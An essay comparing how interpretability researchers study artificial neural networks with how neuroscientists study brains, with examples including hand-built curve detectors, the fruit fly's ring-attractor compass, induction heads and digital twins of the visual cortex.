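In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues set weights by hand to make artificial versions of the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They based the weights on their explanation of the trained units, in which a curve detector combines signals from units that detect short lines. Lines that follow the curve excite the detector, and lines that cut across the curve inhibit it. The artificial units responded to curves in much the same way as the trained ones, which is strong evidence that this rule can produce curve detectors. Showing that the rule captures everything the rest of InceptionV1 needs from these detectors also requires measuring how well the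 network classifies images with the artificial units in place.

The related tests on language models are less strict. Tigges and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with values that another language model predicted from written descriptions, so nobody had to state exactly how a neuron computes its activation. Braun and colleagues changed weights by hand, but to edit the emoticon mechanism rather than to rebuild it from an explanation.

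ARC's tidy, hand-written version of the two-unit network always picks the right position unless the two numbers are equal, while the trained network occasionally gets it wrong. The hand-written network is more accurate, but it doesn't explain the trained network's mistakes. To understand the trained network, we have to compare the two networks' outputs on each input, including the inputs that the trained network gets wrong.

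The replacement may also use a different method from the original. A clock network and a pizza network could produce the same answers, so researchers could not tell from swapping them which method the original used. To find out, they would have to replace smaller parts or patch the intermediate steps. The test is most informative when the replaced part is small and its output feeds into many other computations, because the replacement then has to be right in many respects at once.

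Neuroscientists don't know the right answer either, and they can rarely replace part of a brain with one built from their explanation. The cochlear implant comes close. It does the job of damaged inner-ear cells by turning sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, and many deaf people can understand speech with it. This shows that its designers know a good deal about which signals the nerve needs. But the implant sends a much cruder signal than a healthy ear, and the brain often takes months to learn to use it, so part of the success is due to the brain adapting. When researchers replace part of an artificial network, the other weights stay fixed, so the rest of the network can't adapt to the new part.

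## What makes brains easier or harder to study apart from access

Engineers could design the cochlear implant without full access to the ear or the brain, partly because the inner ear is laid out by pitch. Cells for high tones sit at one end of a spiral tube and cells for low tones at the other, so the position of an electrode largely determines the pitch a person hears. Brains have a lot of this kind of spatial structure, much more than language models do. But developers know how they trained a language model, while nobody knows in detail how a brain learns. Which system is easier to study also depends on which brain and which network we compare.

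### Cell types, regions and wiring

Neuroscientists can often sort neurons into types by their shape, where they send signals and which genes they use, before knowing what the neurons do. By 2024, they had sorted the roughly 140,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain into more than 8,000 types.

Cell types can greatly reduce how much there is to explain. 1,000 neurons have 999,000 possible one-way connections between them. But if the neurons belong to ten types, and the types determine which neurons connect, 10 × 10 = 100 rules describe the whole circuit. This is a bit like weight sharing in a convolutional network, except that cells of the same type are similar, not identical. Researchers can also use genes to target one type, for example by switching off only those cells with optogenetics.

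A language model has attention heads and MLP neurons, but no finer types. All the neurons in an MLP follow the same formula and start training with random weights. Researchers can group them by what they have learned to do, but only after analysing the network, so the groups can't guide that analysis from the start.

But knowing a neuron's type doesn't tell us what it computes. *From genes to dynamics*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that researchers need to connect the genetic identity of cells with the activity of the whole population. Single neurons in brains can also be polysemantic. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of dopamine neurons, which respond both to how valuable an event is and to how much it stands out. Ba and colleagues separated the two responses with a type of sparse autoencoder, but Ba asks whether the components it finds are the true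 ones. Interpretability researchers have the same doubt about the features they find in artificial networks.

A neuron's location is also a clue to what it does. Long connections take up space and use energy, so neurons that work together tend to be close to each other. Many regions are in the same place in different people and in different species. The visual cortex is at the back of the brain in both humans and mice, so what researchers learn about one animal helps them decide where to look in another. In an MLP, unit 5 is no closer to unit 6 than to unit 3,000. If researchers retrain the network from a new random start, a unit with the same function could be anywhere in the layer or not exist at all.

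Most of a brain's long-range wiring forms before birth and changes little afterwards. Even recovery from a stroke depends largely on neurons near the damaged area. A region's function can still vary, though. Artificial networks also have fixed wiring, yet they can learn very different tasks just by changing the strengths of their connections. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex responds when they read Braille. Anatomy therefore gives neuroscientists a good first guess about what a region does, but they still have to test it.

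### A compass in the fly's brain

A fruit fly needs to keep track of its heading to walk in a straight line. Neuroscientists had a theory of how a brain could do this long before they found the fly's circuit. In the 1990s, they proposed that rats have a ring attractor, a set of neurons that behave as if they formed a ring, with each neuron standing for one direction. Active neurons excite their neighbours and inhibit the rest, so there is only one bump of activity, and its position represents the animal's heading.

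Suppose a ring has eight neurons, 45° apart, and at each step

new activity = max(0, own activity − total activity of the other seven).

If only neuron 1 is active, with a strength of 1, it stays active indefinitely and the ring remembers the heading. Now suppose an experimenter also activates neuron 5 with a strength of 1.5. At the next step, neuron 1 falls to zero because 1 − 1.5 is negative, and neuron 5 has a strength of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The bump has jumped to the opposite side. (This version leaves out the excitation between neighbours, which makes a real bump several neurons wide.)

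In the fly, the ring is visible under a microscope. One type of neuron fills a doughnut-shaped region, and each cell occupies a wedge of it. In 2015, Seelig and Jayaraman recorded these neurons in flies walking on a small ball. They saw a single bump of activity that moved around the ring as the fly turned, even in the dark, although errors built up over time. Two years later, Kim and colleagues used light to activate another part of the ring, and the old bump disappeared as a new one formed there. Other researchers found a second type of cell that moves the bump by receiving its signal and returning it slightly further along the ring. One set of these cells shifts the bump clockwise and another shifts it anticlockwise, and the fly's turning direction determines which set is more active.

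These researchers had far less than full observability, since they did not know the connection strengths and recorded only a few types of neuron at a time. But they knew what the circuit was for, could find the same cells in every fly, and had a theory that made definite predictions. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* cites the ring attractor as an example of a good theory, because a single equation explains both how the neurons respond to direction and how the animal updates its heading from its own movements. People can work through a theory this short in their heads.

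The networks that learned modular addition also represented numbers as points on a circle. The order of their units doesn't reveal this circle, so researchers had to find it mathematically. They could then check their formulas against the network's score for every possible answer, which is far more precise than any test of the fly's compass.

The fly's compass is unusually easy to study. Rats also have neurons for direction, but neighbouring cells don't represent neighbouring directions, so their anatomy doesn't reveal a ring. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) points out that many complex behaviours have resisted mechanistic explanation altogether, and suggests that neuroscientists may need to rethink what understanding means.

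### A known training history

Developers know the architecture of their network, the data they trained it on and the rule that changed its weights. That rule is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Brains may do something similar, but nobody can yet measure how they learn. In Brain Inspired's *BI 219 Xaq Pitkow*, the neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow calls our ignorance of how learning works the "biggest gaping hole in neuroscience".

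The units of an artificial network are also much simpler than neurons. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. Neuroscientists may therefore have to explain what happens inside each neuron as well as between neurons. The science historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems are not wired like artificial networks at all.

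Researchers can also go back to earlier stages of a network's training. The public Pythia suite includes 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training, along with the order of its training data. Researchers can use these copies to find when a mechanism appears, or restart training from any of them with different data.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues used copies of models saved during training to study induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later contains "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely. These heads formed during a short period early in training, as the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text. To test whether this was a coincidence, the researchers changed the architecture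 to make induction heads easier to form. The heads then formed earlier, and so did the improvement. Neuroscientists can watch a young animal's brain develop, but they can't restore that brain to an earlier state and raise the animal differently.

Training data can help researchers decide between explanations of a model's behavior. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that open language models did much better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared often in their training data. If the models had applied a general rule for arithmetic, the frequency of the numbers should have made little difference. Outsiders can't make this comparison for most commercial models, because companies usually keep the training data private.

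Knowing a neural network's training objective is of limited use in working out what its parts do. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which can require grammar, geography, arithmetic or knowledge of a programming language. We can't tell from the objective which of these a particular neuron helps with. Similarly, evolution favours animals that leave more offspring, but to explain the fly's compass, researchers needed to know that a fly has to keep track of its heading. They could learn this by watching flies, but nobody has a list of the smaller problems a language model solves to make its predictions.

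Language models also do far more than a fly. The circuit for choosing between Mary and John covers one kind of sentence, and the same heads may do other jobs in other texts. It is fairer to compare a large language model with a human brain, which also has a huge range of abilities, and the fly's compass with a small network. Even among small systems, full access doesn't always lead to a better explanation. Neuroscientists have a good explanation of the fly's compass, whereas much of ARC's 432-weight network remains unexplained. ARC's standard is much stricter, since nobody has tried to use the strengths of a fly's synapses to derive how often it misjudges its heading. Still, a clear purpose and recognisable parts can apparently make up for a lot of missing data.

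### What neuroscientists make of the exchange

The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes how neuroscience and machine learning have been adopting each other's goals. Neuroscientists increasingly build models to predict brain activity, and the Brain-Score project ranks models by how well they predict recordings. Machine learning researchers have become more interested in causes, and have borrowed or reinvented many of neuroscience's tools.

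The essay argues that explanation in machine learning "inevitably runs into the same problems" as in neuroscience. It cites the proofs that finding circuits can be intractable and the cases in which an intervention led researchers to assign a function to the wrong part. It also warns about methods that summarise the activity of many neurons with a few numbers. Suppose two units always have equal activations in the training data, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Their average then describes both perfectly. But if two new inputs produce (3, 1) and (1, 3), the average is 2 for both, even though the network may process those inputs very differently.

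These problems are serious, but they don't make the two fields equally hard. Researchers found many of them in artificial networks because they could compare a summary or an intervention with what the network did. The same mistakes could easily go unnoticed in a brain. The essay supports the exchange between the fields, largely because this exchange exposes the limits of their tools. It says neuroscientists still use the flawed ones mainly because they have nothing better.

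Better recordings have not been enough to explain how brains work. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looks back at a 2014 collection of predictions about the field. He thinks that projects to build new tools have succeeded, but that methods of analysis are "not dissimilar to what they used to be, with one conspicuous exception". Ba likewise finds that there is still no theory of how neural computation produces intelligent behaviour, despite a decade of major advances in recording. Neural activity may even have become harder to explain as researchers have moved from tightly controlled tasks to freely moving animals, because many things they don't control now affect it. Ba suggests testing both animals and artificial networks on puzzles and games, whose clear rules leave fewer algorithms to consider.

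*Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (The Transmitter, 2026) interviews David Sussillo, a Stanford computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, about how neuroscience and AI have grown apart. According to the interview, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and AI researchers may still learn from neuroscience in the long term.

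### Full access to a model of a brain

AI already gives neuroscientists full access to a substitute for a brain. They record how the brain responds to many stimuli, train an artificial network to predict these responses, and experiment on the network. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, which Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained on recordings of mice watching action films. The twin can predict how the neurons will respond to new images. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a model that predicts the human brain's response to almost any sight or sound, so that researchers can test theories without human subjects.

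Researchers can run such a model on millions of images, compute gradients and ablate any unit. But the results are about the model, and they apply to the brain only as far as the two agree. Suppose a neuron responds to brightness, but every bright scene in the training films also contains motion. The model might learn to use the motion instead:

| Scene | Brightness | Motion | Neuron's response | Model's prediction |
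|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and moving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dark and still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright and still | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model perfectly predicts the neuron's responses to the films, which contain only the first two kinds of scene. Someone who experimented on the model would find that removing the motion removes the response, and would wrongly conclude that the neuron detects motion. More film of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. One photograph of a bright, still scene would be enough, but the researchers would have to show it to the mouse, not just the model.

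In 2019, Walker, Tolias and colleagues tested their model by using it to generate the image that should activate each neuron most, then showing the images to the same mice. The real neurons responded more strongly to these images than to ones generated by a simpler model. Many of the images contained more complicated patterns than the simple edges that textbooks associate with this part of the brain. The experiment is good evidence that such images don't reflect only the model, at least for the neurons tested.

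Researchers can also check models of the brain against known results. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, networks trained to predict brain scans reproduced many findings from decades of earlier experiments. The networks learned a brain area's preference for a category even when their training images did not include that category. According to the paper, the predictions are not yet perfect, and insights from the model are useful only to the extent that it approximates the brain well.

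Neuroscientists can also build a simulation from a wiring map. *Connectomes* calls the result a twin of the wiring, not of the living brain. Researchers have to guess whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory based on the chemical it probably uses, and guess its strength based on the number of synapses. Simple simulations of this kind have made useful predictions, but only about groups of neurons. In the worm *C. elegans*, such guesses can be far from the measured signals.

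### Does a model that predicts a brain explain it?

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in large models trained on brain data. In November 2026, Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether accurately predicting brain activity helps researchers understand the brain, and whether understanding the brain also requires modeling the body.

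A common objection is that such a model replaces one black box with another. Thompson gives the example of a network that learns to classify sounds and predicts activity in the brain's auditory areas better than any model designed by hand. Because nobody designed its features, we don't know what they represent, and we now have two systems to explain. Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists trade understanding for predictive accuracy. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises a similar doubt. We can use Newton's laws to explain to a child why people on a spinning chair speed up when they pull in their arms and legs, but there may be no comparably short account of how a model with a vast number of parameters predicts behaviour.

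Crook and Kaestner reject the trade-off. They distinguish understanding a model from understanding the thing it models, and argue that even a rather unintelligible model can help with the second, as long as researchers can interpret the model and combine it with other evidence. *Explanatory models in neuroscience (2021)* goes further, arguing that some artificial networks already count as mechanistic models of brains, provided that researchers match the networks' parts to the brain's in the right way. Thompson adds that people's sense of what is intelligible changes as they develop new tools, so a model that makes no sense today may make sense later.

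Accurate prediction seems unlikely to hinder understanding. Researchers can use a predictive model to choose the few animal experiments most worth doing, and they can derive a simple theory, such as the ring attractor, from a complicated model as well as from raw recordings. But the model is an artificial network, so to find that theory they have to decide how to divide the network into parts, deal with rival explanations and cope with its size, just as they would with a language model. The model's internal units also need not correspond to neurons, so ablating a unit is not the same as silencing a cell.

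Changing the model is one way to narrow the gap. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, notes that AI models were not built to explain the brain and proposes treating them like laboratory animals that researchers can perturb and evolve. For example, they can train a language model further so that its activations resemble brain activity recorded during a natural task.

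The second part of the debate is about what the model leaves out. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body inevitably shapes how a brain works, since the two evolved together. *Virtual brain models* calls large-scale simulations "locked-in" because they have no senses or body to connect them to the world, and says they also can't learn. An episode of the podcast Mindscape with Brunton about the fly's wiring describes linking circuits to bodily movement as a big next step.

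When a fly turns left, for example, the scene in front of it shifts to the right, so the bump in its compass could be following either what the fly sees or how it moves. A model trained only on what the fly sees might predict the bump well in daylight but leave out the signals from the body. Seelig and Jayaraman could tell that the fly uses its own movements because the bump kept turning after they switched off the lights.
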